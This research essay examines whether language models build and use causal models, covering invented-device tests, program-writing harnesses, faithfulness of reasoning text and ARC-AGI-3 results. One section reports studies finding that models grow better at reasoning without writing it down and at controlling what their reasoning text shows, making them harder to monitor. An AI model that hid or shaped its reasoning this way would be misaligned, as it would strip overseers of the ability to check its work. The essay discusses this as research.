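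Questions about single links are the easiest to get right without a causal model. If the description includes the clause "the dax lights the zib," the language model can repeat it. A better question involves a device with eight parts and several routes between them. Whether holding one part fixed keeps the last one dark then depends on whether another route is open, so no single clause gives the answer. The earlier test of rewriting one clause also works better on such devices. If the answers change correctly with the rewritten clause across many devices, the language model must be combining the clauses as the wiring requires.

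Answers alone can therefore give strong evidence that a model handles new systems, distinguishes setting a part's state from observing it, and uses the causal connections given in the prompt. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes a model that recognises a changed premise and reasons coherently from it as having internalised the causal structure "at least behaviorally".

If the prompt describes the invented system or gives its program, it already contains the causal model, and the language model only has to read and apply it. Correct answers are stronger evidence that the language model built a causal model from the context when the prompt contains only a record of the system's behaviour, because the language model then has to infer the causal structure itself.

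Right answers also can't show that the model used the same representation for every question. The description stays in the prompt, so the model could reread it for each question and work out only what that question needs. Wrong answers can be more informative. If a model misreads one clause and then answers ten questions exactly as that misreading implies, it probably relied on one record of the device, since separate shortcuts would be unlikely to fail in the same way. That record could still be in the activations or, for a model such as o4-mini, in the reasoning text it writes before answering.

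## Causal models written out as reasoning text or programs

When a language model writes "the wug stays still" before it answers, those words enter every later run of the network at the first layer. Every layer can then use that result on the next run, even if the network first reached it in a late layer.

Suppose the dax device has a fourth part, the fep. The dax turns the wug and the fep, and the zib lights if either of them turns. If someone holds the wug still and pulls the dax, a language model can write "the wug is still", then "the fep turns", then "the zib lights". Each line requires only one clause of the description and the lines above it, so a device with a longer causal chain takes more lines of text but no more layers in the model. If the prompt contains only a log of experiments, the model can also work out once which parts affect which, write that down, and use it for every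 later question.

A wrong line of reasoning also becomes input to the lines after it. If each line were right 97% of the time, a chain of 23 lines would be entirely right only about half the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested twelve language models on tracking a changing state and found that their unaided accuracy fell below 50% between 19 and 31 steps. On one test, the models scored 17% to 42% with reasoning text alone and 76% to 94% with tools. It may therefore work better to have the language model write down the causal model and ordinary software compute what follows from it.

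### Replacing background knowledge with a small model

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a system that divides the work this way, described in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. They call the design a Model Synthesis Architecture and propose it as an account of how people reason. The system is a harness, meaning software that takes a language model through a fixed procedure.

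The design addresses a problem with causal models that people build in advance. Almost anything could affect who wins a canoe race, including an injury, a borrowed oar or a bad night's sleep, and no ready-made model includes everything. Ideally, a reasoner would compute

P(A | τ, K)

where A is the answer, τ is the problem as stated and K is everything the reasoner knows. This usually takes far too much computation, and most of K is irrelevant. The reasoner can instead select a relevant part of it, K′, so that

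P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | τ, K)

and then build a small causal model M for this one problem, so that

P(A | M) ≈ P(A | τ, K′)

Both approximations can fail. If K′ leaves out the injury, no later calculation can take it into account. If M includes the injury but gets its effect wrong, the engine will compute precise answers from an incorrect model.

### An injured shoulder

Wong and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B as the language model and wrote the causal models in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. A program in such a language makes random choices, so each run produces one possible version of events. In one of their short stories, or vignettes, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits Kay's pulling from then on. The system handles this in five stages:

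1. **Parsing.** Llama translates the sentence into a condition: Kay pulled a muscle in match 1 and beat Avery in match 1. It also translates the questions, such as how strong Kay is. At this stage the code refers to functions that don't exist yet.
2. **Background.** Llama writes down in English what else matters. For example, such injuries are rare, they affect later matches, and stronger athletes probably try harder.
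3. **Dependency graph.** Llama lists what depends on what. An athlete's pull depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury, and the result depends on how hard each team pulls. Llama produces eight versions of the background and graph, scores them and keeps the best.
4. **Program.** Llama defines the missing functions. Each athlete has a 5% chance of injury in a match, and an injury multiplies the athlete's pull by 0.7.
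5. **Inference.** WebPPL runs the program repeatedly, discards every run that doesn't match the story and computes the answers from the rest.

If Kay's strength is 60 and effort is 80%, the program gives a pull of 48 before the injury and 33.6 after it. Avery, with a strength of 50 and the same effort, pulls 40 and would lose the first match but win a rematch. Llama had to supply the 5% chance of injury and the 0.7 multiplier for its effect, because the vignette gives neither. The inference is slow because 19 out of 20 runs contain no injury to Kay in match 1, so collecting 500 usable runs takes at least 10,000 attempts on average.

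The program may also differ from the description. In Llama's background text, an injury affects later matches, but the program checks for injuries with a function whose name ends in "inclusive". If the function includes the current match, the program treats Kay as having beaten Avery with an injured shoulder, and the engine will infer that Kay is stronger than the story implies.

### Comparing the system with people

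The experiments used tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In each sport, the result depended on an athlete's constant strength and on either effort or shooting accuracy, which varied. Each vignette came with eight questions about these qualities and about future matches. People gave five answers to each question, which showed how uncertain they were.

In the first experiment, 78 people read full descriptions of how strength and effort combine to decide a match. In the second, 80 people read descriptions that named strength and effort but left out how they combine. In the third, 20 people invented details that would change their own predictions, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle, and another 20 then judged nine vignettes containing such details.

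Wong and colleagues compared people's answers with those of the full system, Llama answering directly, and Llama answering after writing reasoning text. The full system generally agreed with people about as well as one random half of the participants agreed with the other. Llama alone agreed with people less well overall, with or without reasoning text. The gap between the full system and Llama alone was wider for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, which earlier published studies had used, but the two did about equally well on biathlon. The full system's advantage was greatest in the third experiment, with the invented details.

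Llama tended to give too much weight to surprising results. In one canoe vignette, an athlete's team usually beat teams that included a particular rival but lost once. People still judged the rival to be weak, but Llama rated the rival as strong and predicted that the rival's team would win next time, even when it wrote out its reasoning. The programs include effort as a separate cause, so a lack of effort can explain away a single odd result.

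But the comparison favours the full system. Llama's prompt included complete worked examples from the other two sports when it wrote programs, but only the instructions and the vignette when it answered alone. Canoe racing and tug-of-war have nearly the same causal structure, so Llama could have adapted one program to produce the other. Llama-3.1-70B is also a 2024 model, and Wong and colleagues expect leading reasoning models to be better at both answering directly and writing programs.

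The third experiment is better evidence that the system can build something new, because the invented details required variables missing from the original stories, but it still mostly rearranged pieces from its examples. The system struggled to represent an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers gave it functions for the order of events.

### Whether inference by an outside engine counts

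The main argument for counting this as building a causal model, even though the engine does the inference, is that the engine contains no information about sport. It runs any valid WebPPL program in the same way, so the variables, causal links and numbers all come from Llama and the vignette. Changing the 0.7 to 1 would change the predictions about Kay, whereas using another sound inference method would give the same answers apart from random error. One program also answers all eight questions, so it meets the reusability condition.

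The argument against crediting Llama with a causal model is that it can write the program without working out what follows from the causal links. In the first experiment, the description is already almost a program in English. Turning "strength, modified by effort" into a multiplication may be only translation, which doesn't require the ability to predict what would happen if something changed. Llama's answers also matched people's less closely when it had to draw the conclusions itself, which suggests that it can't reliably reason with the causal structures it can write down.

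The translation argument is weaker for the second and third experiments, because the descriptions left out causal links that Llama had to supply. But those links could be wrong in a way the experiments couldn't detect. One added detail was that Quinn had never competed in a canoe race. Llama's program defined an inexperienced racer as one whose strength and effort were both below certain thresholds, so inexperience depended on strength and effort but didn't affect them. Given that Quinn is inexperienced, the engine correctly infers that Quinn is probably slow. But if a coach gave Quinn experience, the program would predict no improvement, because the definition doesn't make experience affect speed.

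Wong and colleagues asked only for inferences and predictions from what had happened, so the reversed link may not have made the system's answers any worse. In their final check on a program, they tested only whether it ran and returned answers. *RefineStat* (2025) reports that language models asked directly for statistical models often write flawed programs, and adds statistical checks that trigger a rewrite of the faulty part. Such checks improve reliability, but a program with a reversed link can still fit every observation.

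A language model and an outside inference engine can therefore build a causal model together and answer from it, as long as the program gets the causal links right, but the language model alone does only the building. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model receives a record of an agent's movements instead of a description, and writes many Python programs that could explain them. Agents that explore an unknown environment can also test their programs by acting.

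### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning text

When a language model writes a program and an inference engine runs it, the answer must depend on the program because the engine has no other input. A language model that writes reasoning text before answering can still use the original prompt and its own activations. The text and the answer could therefore agree because the same activations produced both, even if the answer doesn't depend on the text.

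To find out, researchers change the text and see what happens to the answer. *LIFT* (2025) calls reasoning text faithful if the answer causally depends on its steps. It scores each step by

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where q is the question, a the answer, r the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the same reasoning with step i changed. If changing "the fep turns" to "the fep is still" lowers the probability of "the zib lights" from 90% to 30%, the step scores about 1.1. If the probability stays at 90%, it scores 0.

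Results from experiments of this kind seem to conflict. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or deleting a single step rarely mattered, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. But in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) found that changing one step usually changed the answer exactly as they had predicted.

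The difference probably comes from how the two studies edited the reasoning. The first study left the rest of the reasoning in place, so later steps still contained the correct results. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane cut the text off after the changed step and let the model continue from there. They also used problems with little redundancy. Each prompt listed facts about made-up names, in the form "the r of X is Y", and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each name it reached.

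In Qwen3-4B, replacing a name in the text led to the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time. The researchers also edited the activations without changing the text. They changed one fact in the prompt so that the model wrote a different name at that step, recorded the activations there, and inserted them into the original run. At layer 8 of 36, this produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the activations at a random position.

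Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much the model relies on its written steps. They may be right, but editing the activations may instead understate that reliance, because the original name was still in the text and later tokens could attend to it in the layers below the edit. Even editing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so the method seems to miss some real effects.

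The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps by the same measure. The activation edit worked 68% of the time on chains of two facts and 30% on chains of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this drop as a sign that the reasoning text becomes mere narration as problems get harder. But the model still had to follow the rest of the new chain correctly after the edit. It had solved only 120 of the 250 original problems in the required format, so some failures may just be mistakes.

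In these experiments, small models often use what they write, but they mostly write states rather than causal structure. A name reached halfway along a chain records a state, like "the fep turns", while the facts that determine the next name stay in the prompt. To test whether a model uses written structure, researchers would have to edit a sentence such as "the dax turns the fep" in the reasoning text. They would also have to prevent the model from rereading the description, for example by giving it only a log from which to infer the wiring.

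A reader can't tell which steps matter just by following the argument. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests for dependence between steps by deleting an earlier one and having the model write a later one again, always choosing the most probable token so that chance plays no part. If the later step's meaning changes, it depended on the deleted one. For the dax device, this test would show whether "the zib lights" depends on "the fep turns" or only comes after it.

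### Reasoning without writing it down

The small Qwen models may rely on their text because they can't follow six links in a single run. Larger models need written reasoning less. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models get better at reasoning without writing as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so pretraining that improves prediction also improves this ability.

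*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collects further evidence of the same correlation. Some changes to the architecture also help. The post cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. This would relax the limit that makes writing useful, because a result from a late layer could go through the layers again without becoming text.

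The OpenAI study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning text contains. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar trend in pre-release tests of models.

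Training can strengthen the link between a model's reasoning text and its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for reasoning text that carries more information about its output. This made the text more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. However, the reward doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the text, since the text can also carry information about the answer when a hidden process produces both.

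A causal model of the task could therefore be in the activations or in the text, depending on the problem. With a device of three or four parts, a current language model may be able to work out the answer in its activations, and any steps it writes may add nothing. With a long chain, the text is more likely to hold results that the network needs, while the description of how the parts connect stays in the prompt or in an earlier written summary. Even then, writing doesn't guarantee success, and the reasoning models that Lepori and colleagues tested on word grids didn't consistently benefit from it.

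Better performance without written reasoning is also not direct evidence of a causal model in the activations, because pretraining could improve a network's shortcuts too.

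## Learning the rules of an unknown environment by acting in it

A language model that can act and see the results can catch a reversed causal link, like the one in Llama's canoe-racing program, by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect follows.

In the two-lamp example, an agent might start out treating the three possible wirings as equally likely. If it switches on the first lamp ten times and the second lights nine times, and then switches on the second lamp ten times and the first lights five times, the probability that the first lamp drives the second rises to about 98%.

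Records of other people's actions are less useful. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) prove that a predictor trained on such records can stay wrong no matter how many records it has, if something unrecorded influenced both the actions and their results. For example, if a shop's staff mark an order as urgent only after they have packed it, the records will make the label look like a way to speed up packing. In Song and Cai's simulation, strengthening the hidden influence raised such a predictor's mean squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a predictor that had the true causal structure stayed at 0.040.

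An agent that chooses its own actions avoids this problem, but some experiments are still hard to carry out. The agent that Lampinen and colleagues trained could set any variable in its environment directly. In a game, an agent usually controls only its own moves. To turn a key blue, it first has to discover what can change the key's colour, and then it may need a dozen moves to make the change.

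### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, has up to seven actions, such as arrow keys and clicks, and has to work out what the shapes are, what the actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for its official tests and another 55 for a competition.

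The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, give the formula. For an agent that completes the first k of a game's L levels, it is

(1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + k·s_k) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

where s_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²), h_l is the human baseline's number of actions on level l, and a_l is the agent's. A cap prevents very fast levels from making up for unfinished ones. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent learned the rules slowly or planned badly, not that it never learned them.

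The table shows official scores since the launch. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. A provider adapter, which runs the model through its developer's interface, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
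| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) gives the September scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest standard scores. ARC Prize's results page lists the highest scores for the last three models. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

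Zeng and colleagues had already reported about 99% on the public games in July, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They reached that figure by rerunning low-scoring games with a stronger model and keeping the higher score. Their September paper reports 99.2% with Claude Fable 5 on every game. Fable 5's training data ended in January, before the games came out, so the model can't have memorised them. But harness designers can still tune a harness on public games, so the adapter scores on semi-private games are better evidence that the method works on new games.

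### Writing the rules of a game as a program

In the harness Schema, the language model writes the rules of the game as a program while it plays. OPINE-World and several other harnesses use a similar method. The model decides what to do next, and Schema provides tools for four operations:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current screen and a possible action and predicts the next screen. The program defines what counts as an object and how each action affects it. It also has a memory for anything the screen doesn't show.
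2. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and lists the ones it predicts wrongly. The model uses this list to revise the program.
3. The model picks a target, and the harness searches inside the program for moves that reach it, without using any moves in the real game. The target can be the end of the level or a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
4. The harness makes the planned moves one at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the remaining moves and returns the result to the model.

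In one level, the program predicted that an orange key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The program explained 138 of the 139 moves so far, but it had no rule for an object that changes the key's colour. With that rule added, it explained all 139, and a search through 795 distinct situations found a way to complete the level.

Such a program is a causal model of the game, because one can replace a single rule without changing the others. But a program that matches every past move can still be wrong about moves the agent hasn't tried. In another level of the game, refuelling stations work only once. A version of Schema without the last check treated them as reusable, ignored the first wrong prediction and continued for 42 more actions until it ran out of energy.

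Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the models' ordinary coding harnesses, which let the models keep notes and run code. These are the scores on the public games.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

In the official basic harness, the same four set-ups scored between 1.2% and 20.2%.

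The researchers then removed parts of Schema and tested it with Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions. The full harness scored 72.9%. It scored 62.3% without the check against past moves, 59.2% without the search, and 52.4% without the comparison during play, which interrupts a plan when the program makes a wrong prediction. Replacing the program with a prose description of the rules gave 58.8%, so prose did better than a program without that comparison.

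Schema also provides good evidence of reuse. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, GPT-6 Astra learned around action 2,600 that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed the model's context at least 20 times, the rule was still in the program, and the agent used it to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze. Every move had the predicted result.

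### Wrong beliefs and familiar games

To find out how players arrive at the rules, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They collected 144 successful games from 64 people and compared them with 250 published runs by language models, 150 of which used harnesses. They divided the games' rules into 354 mechanisms of the form

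if C(x, a) = 1, then x′[V] = E(x, a)

where x is the state of the game, a is the player's action, V is the set of parts that change and E gives their new values in the next state x′. One mechanism, for example, is that clicking a green support removes it. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the annotation, including working out when each player first understood a mechanism. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements and found 97 correct.

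In the 119 successful runs with three of the harnesses, Liu and colleagues found 593 wrong beliefs about mechanisms that the agents had accepted as true. The agents corrected 451 of them (76%), and people corrected 11 of their 15 (73%). The models' count may be higher partly because they wrote more of their beliefs down. The high correction rate shows that successful agents revise their beliefs when the game contradicts them. But the other 142 beliefs had no recorded correction, so an agent can also win with a partly wrong model of the game.

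The agents recognised 7.3% to 11.3% of mechanisms before they first took effect, depending on the model and harness, compared with 4.0% for people. Some of these cases come from prior knowledge, as when a player guesses that a green square is the goal. Others may come from clues on the screen or from earlier levels.

The successful agents also compared the games with familiar ones in 22% of their runs, and the people did so in 26% of theirs. One agent used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours, to interpret a game. Another thought of peg solitaire. A person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then gave up the idea when it didn't behave like one.

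These analogies weaken the evidence that the agents build new causal models. If a game is just Lights Out with different colours, an agent only has to recognise it. An agent that recognises a mechanism after it takes effect may also be relying on recall, because seeing a block slide once may be enough to bring back a familiar rule about sliding blocks. On average, the agents with harnesses recognised mechanisms 24 actions after first triggering them, compared with 91 for people, which could mean faster learning or faster recall.

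However, each game has about 14 mechanisms on average, and the full claim requires only that their arrangement be new. An agent that knows about sliding blocks, keys and mirrors still has to find out which of them a game contains and how they affect one another. Liu and colleagues suggest testing agents on mechanisms that contradict ordinary expectations, and on mechanisms whose effects appear only after a delay or in combination.

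### Hidden rules with fewer clues

DiG-bench avoids visual analogies by presenting its games as short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. In one game, the agent submits strings to learn whether they satisfy a hidden rule, then classifies new ones and loses a life for each mistake. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games in the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. It can therefore find many unfamiliar rules without a program-writing harness.

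A hidden automaton offers even fewer clues. One example is a box with two buttons, a lamp and five internal states that nobody can see. Each press moves the box to a state, which determines whether the lamp is on. There are more than 13 million ways to wire such a box, counting wirings that differ only in state names as one. An agent that could predict the lamp after any series of presses would have learned a structure it is very unlikely to have memorised. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) uses automata learning to study language-model agents. The underlying problem is much older. *Tycho* (2026), which describes another program-writing harness for ARC-AGI-3, cites Edward Moore's 1956 work on experiments with such machines.

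An agent can reason well and still fail on an automaton because it has too few actions to find the rule. Suppose a larger box with two buttons lights its lamp only after one particular series of ten presses. There are 1,024 possible series, so an agent with a few dozen presses would probably miss the right one.

In AutumnBench (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an agent first explores an environment, which may include hidden states and random outcomes, and is then, separately, tested on using what it has learned for other tasks. This tests reuse more directly than a game does, because a player can find a winning move by chance without understanding much else. Zeng and colleagues cite AutumnBench among the tests on which even the strongest models still did worse than people.

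The rules can also change while an agent is using them. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an agent with a role in a field such as healthcare or finance sees a series of cases, each described by several numbers. For each case it chooses one of four actions, from the mildest to the strongest. A hidden rule determines which action is best. The agent can invent its own cases and see how well each action would work. It knows the four possible kinds of rule, but not which one applies or which numbers matter. Partway through, without the agent being told, one relevant number stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect.

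Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 256 such tasks, using a scale where random choices score 0% and perfect ones score 100%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at 67%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 62% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 53%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 8%. More experiments didn't always help, as DeepSeek tried 113 different cases on average but scored lower than Gemini, which tried 88.

Scores rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points when the rule stayed the same, and by 9.4 when the agents could look back at the cases they had already judged. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents often reason well from evidence but struggle to collect it and to notice when it is out of date. The gains only partly support this conclusion, because the eight models averaged 37% and an extra nine points would still leave them at about half the maximum or less. Much of the difficulty must lie in working out the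 rule, at least for the weaker models. The test also didn't include the strongest models available, such as GPT-6 Astra.

The agents in this task know the rule's possible forms in advance, so they mostly select a rule instead of building one. But they can set every input themselves, so their experiments are true interventions, and an agent that only memorised past cases would do badly on new ones.

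### When an explicit causal model helps

A correct causal model may be of little use to an agent that doesn't consult it at the right moment. Song and Cai tested this with language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based world, and customer requests in τ-bench. In some set-ups, the agent received a description of the true causal structure. In others, it used their system, CausalCompose, which records what changes after each action and keeps the links that recur with a consistent direction and delay. It then checks whether the conditions for the agent's next action are met, predicts the action's effects and has the agent revise the action if there is a problem.

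| What the agent used | ALFWorld | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Model of which events follow which | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal structure | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

On the 134 ALFWorld tasks, an agent given the true causal structure completed just one more task than an agent with no explicit model. On airline requests, an agent with a model of which events follow which did better than one given the true structure. CausalCompose did best on all three sets of tasks, but it also checks actions before the agent takes them. These checks may explain much of its advantage over the agent given the true structure, since CausalCompose had to discover the causal links itself.

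A further test on τ-bench supports this, since highlighting the agent's current goal raised its success rate from 45% to 75% when the true causal structure it was given stayed the same. Song and Cai describe most of these results as diagnostic comparisons and give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise. The large effect of highlighting still suggests that a language model can have a correct causal model in its context and fail to apply it, much as smaller models failed to use the word grids in their activations.

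### Credit between model and harness

A harness can raise a language model's score by preserving what the model has worked out or by doing part of the work itself. These have different implications for whether the model learned the environment's rules.

The provider adapter mainly does the first. It contains no rules for any game and doesn't search for moves, yet GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping its reasoning and condensing its context. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard set-up to make comparisons fair. That is a good reason for the official rule, but discarding a model's reasoning after every move artificially handicaps it when the question is whether it can build a causal model.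 Keeping the reasoning doesn't change the weights, and the model itself found the rules that the adapter preserves.

Liu and colleagues' records suggest that forgetting hurts by leading the model to abandon correct conclusions. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra later abandoned 55 of the 221 mechanisms it had correctly recognised, compared with 4 of 132 with the adapter. The comparison is rough because the adapter runs contain less readable evidence of what the model believed, but the difference is large.

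The models themselves have also improved. In the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% by early December. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Both models did this without instructions from a harness.

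Schema contributes more than the adapter does. Its search works out what follows from the program, like the inference engine in the Model Synthesis Architecture. In one level, Opus 4.8 without the search tool had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves, but it planned its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full harness. The language model found the rules in both cases, but much of the efficiency in using them came from the harness.

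The language model needs this help less when it reasons more. On DiG-bench at medium effort, Schema raised GPT-6 Astra's wins from 11 to 19 out of 21. At maximum effort, it raised them only from 19 to 21, though no larger increase was possible.

Smaller models still depend heavily on engineering. An early prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition went to a small open model that, according to ARC Prize, plays by writing and running Python. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, later reached 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model of 176 billion parameters. His agents test hypotheses in short bursts of moves and record confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts in files. He attributes the result to a combination of many design, inference and training choices. After six hours, one of his entries switched to weights with extra reinforcement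 learning, so some of its improvement could come from a better general method in the weights. He trained none of the weights on the test games, so the agent still had to get the rules of each game from its context and files.

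## Experiments that could decide the question

When an agent writes the rules of a game as a program, researchers can change one rule and see what happens. A causal model in a network's activations is harder to find and edit, and nobody seems to have tested one against all five conditions in a single experiment. One proposed protocol could test all five, and researchers have already carried out several parts of it on other tasks.

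### A device that exists only in a log

A program gives nonsense names, such as dax, wug, zib, fep and tov, to the five parts of a device and wires them at random. Five parts allow 29,281 wirings without loops. A part with several causes may need any one of them or all of them to come on, which brings the number of possible devices to 118,466. Each part also comes on by itself in one run out of ten. The prompt contains only a log of runs, with no description of the wiring. In a few of the runs, someone switched one part on or held one part off.

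The random wiring and invented names make it very unlikely that the network is recalling this particular device. They don't rule out a stored catalogue of devices, because 118,466 of them would easily fit in a large network's weights. Researchers should repeat the test with eight parts, which allow more than 780 billion wirings.

Researchers can test whether the network builds its model from the context by removing one link from the device and regenerating the log with the same chance events. The two logs then differ only where the removed link had an effect. A network that assumes a familiar wiring, such as a chain, would give the same answers for both.

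Testing the causal condition requires questions whose answers depend on whether someone sees that a part is on or switches it on. Suppose the dax turns on both the wug and the fep. If someone sees that the wug is on, the dax may well have turned it on, so the probability that the fep is also on is 57%. If someone switches on the wug by hand, the dax is no more likely to be on than before, and the probability for the fep is only 19%. A network that has learned only which parts tend to be on together would answer "probably on" in both cases.

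Each question about an intervention combines two settings, with one part switched on and another held off. No run in the log has both, so a network can't copy the answer from a matching run. It could still copy the result of a run with one of the settings, so the program picks questions for which this gives the wrong answer half the time. The program also adds runs to the log until Bayes' rule, applied to all 118,466 devices, makes each answer at least 95% certain, because otherwise a wrong answer might only mean that the log was too short.

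Showing that the network uses one representation of the device for all its answers takes activation edits as well.

### Interchange tests

The most suitable edits are based on causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and various colleagues have applied to neural networks since *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher starts with a small causal model of how the network might solve a task and matches each variable in the model to part of the network's activations. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if editing a part of the activations always has the same effect on the network's output as setting the matching variable has on the causal model's output.

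Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a task about four objects. The right answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. A natural causal model has one variable for whether each pair matches, and compares the two variables. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The experimenter runs the network on another input whose second pair does match, and copies only the activations that are supposed to represent that pair's variable into the original run. If the causal model is right, the answer should change to "yes", although the original input hasn't changed.

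In general, let b be the original input, s the input that supplies the new activations, V a variable in the causal model and Z the activations matched to it. The swap succeeds if

Network(b, with Z taken from s) = Causal model(b, with V taken from s)

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that succeed, as a measure of how well the causal model fits the network. The measure is useful because no real network matches a simple causal model perfectly.

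Networks rarely store a variable in its own small set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in the four-object task, no set of neurons matched the causal model, but rotating the activation space was enough to reveal it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes how to find such a rotation. A training procedure keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until swapping activations along a few of the rotated directions produces the answers that the causal model predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies the method to a language model, Alpaca, as it decides whether a price lies between two numbers.

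Prakash and colleagues used the same approach with stories about beliefs. They first wrote an algorithm with variables for the order of characters, objects and drinks, then looked for activations that matched those variables. Their algorithm predicted the answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories and unlikely for a network to give by accident.

### Editing a single link

In the five-part device, the experimenter swaps one variable, the link from the wug to the zib. They make two logs, one with the link and one without, and copy the activations that are supposed to represent the link from one run to the other. Every answer that depends on the link should change, and no other answer should. These four questions test both predictions, and each asks for the more likely answer.

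| Question | With the link | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Someone switches on the wug and holds the dax off. Does the zib come on? | yes | no |
| The dax, wug and zib were on in an untouched run. If someone had held the wug off, would the zib have come on? | no | yes |
| Someone switches on the dax and holds the wug off. Does the tov come on? | yes | yes |
| Someone switches on the dax and holds the fep off. Does the tov come on? | no | no |

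The counterfactual question has the most surprising answer. With the link, the wug explains why the zib was on, so the zib would probably have stayed off if the wug had been held off. If there is no link, the zib must have come on by itself, and holding the wug off would have made no difference. If an edit only made the network less likely to output that the zib comes on, the network would answer the first question correctly and this one incorrectly.

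Interchange accuracy can mislead here because an edit that has no effect still leaves the last two answers right and scores 50%, the same as random guessing. A better score is the share of devices for which all four answers are right. Random guessing would score 6%, and an edit that has no effect or flips every answer would score close to 0% if the network answered correctly before the edit. A network that normally gets each question right 90% of the time would get all four right for about 66% of devices, and a successful edit should leave that figure roughly unchanged.

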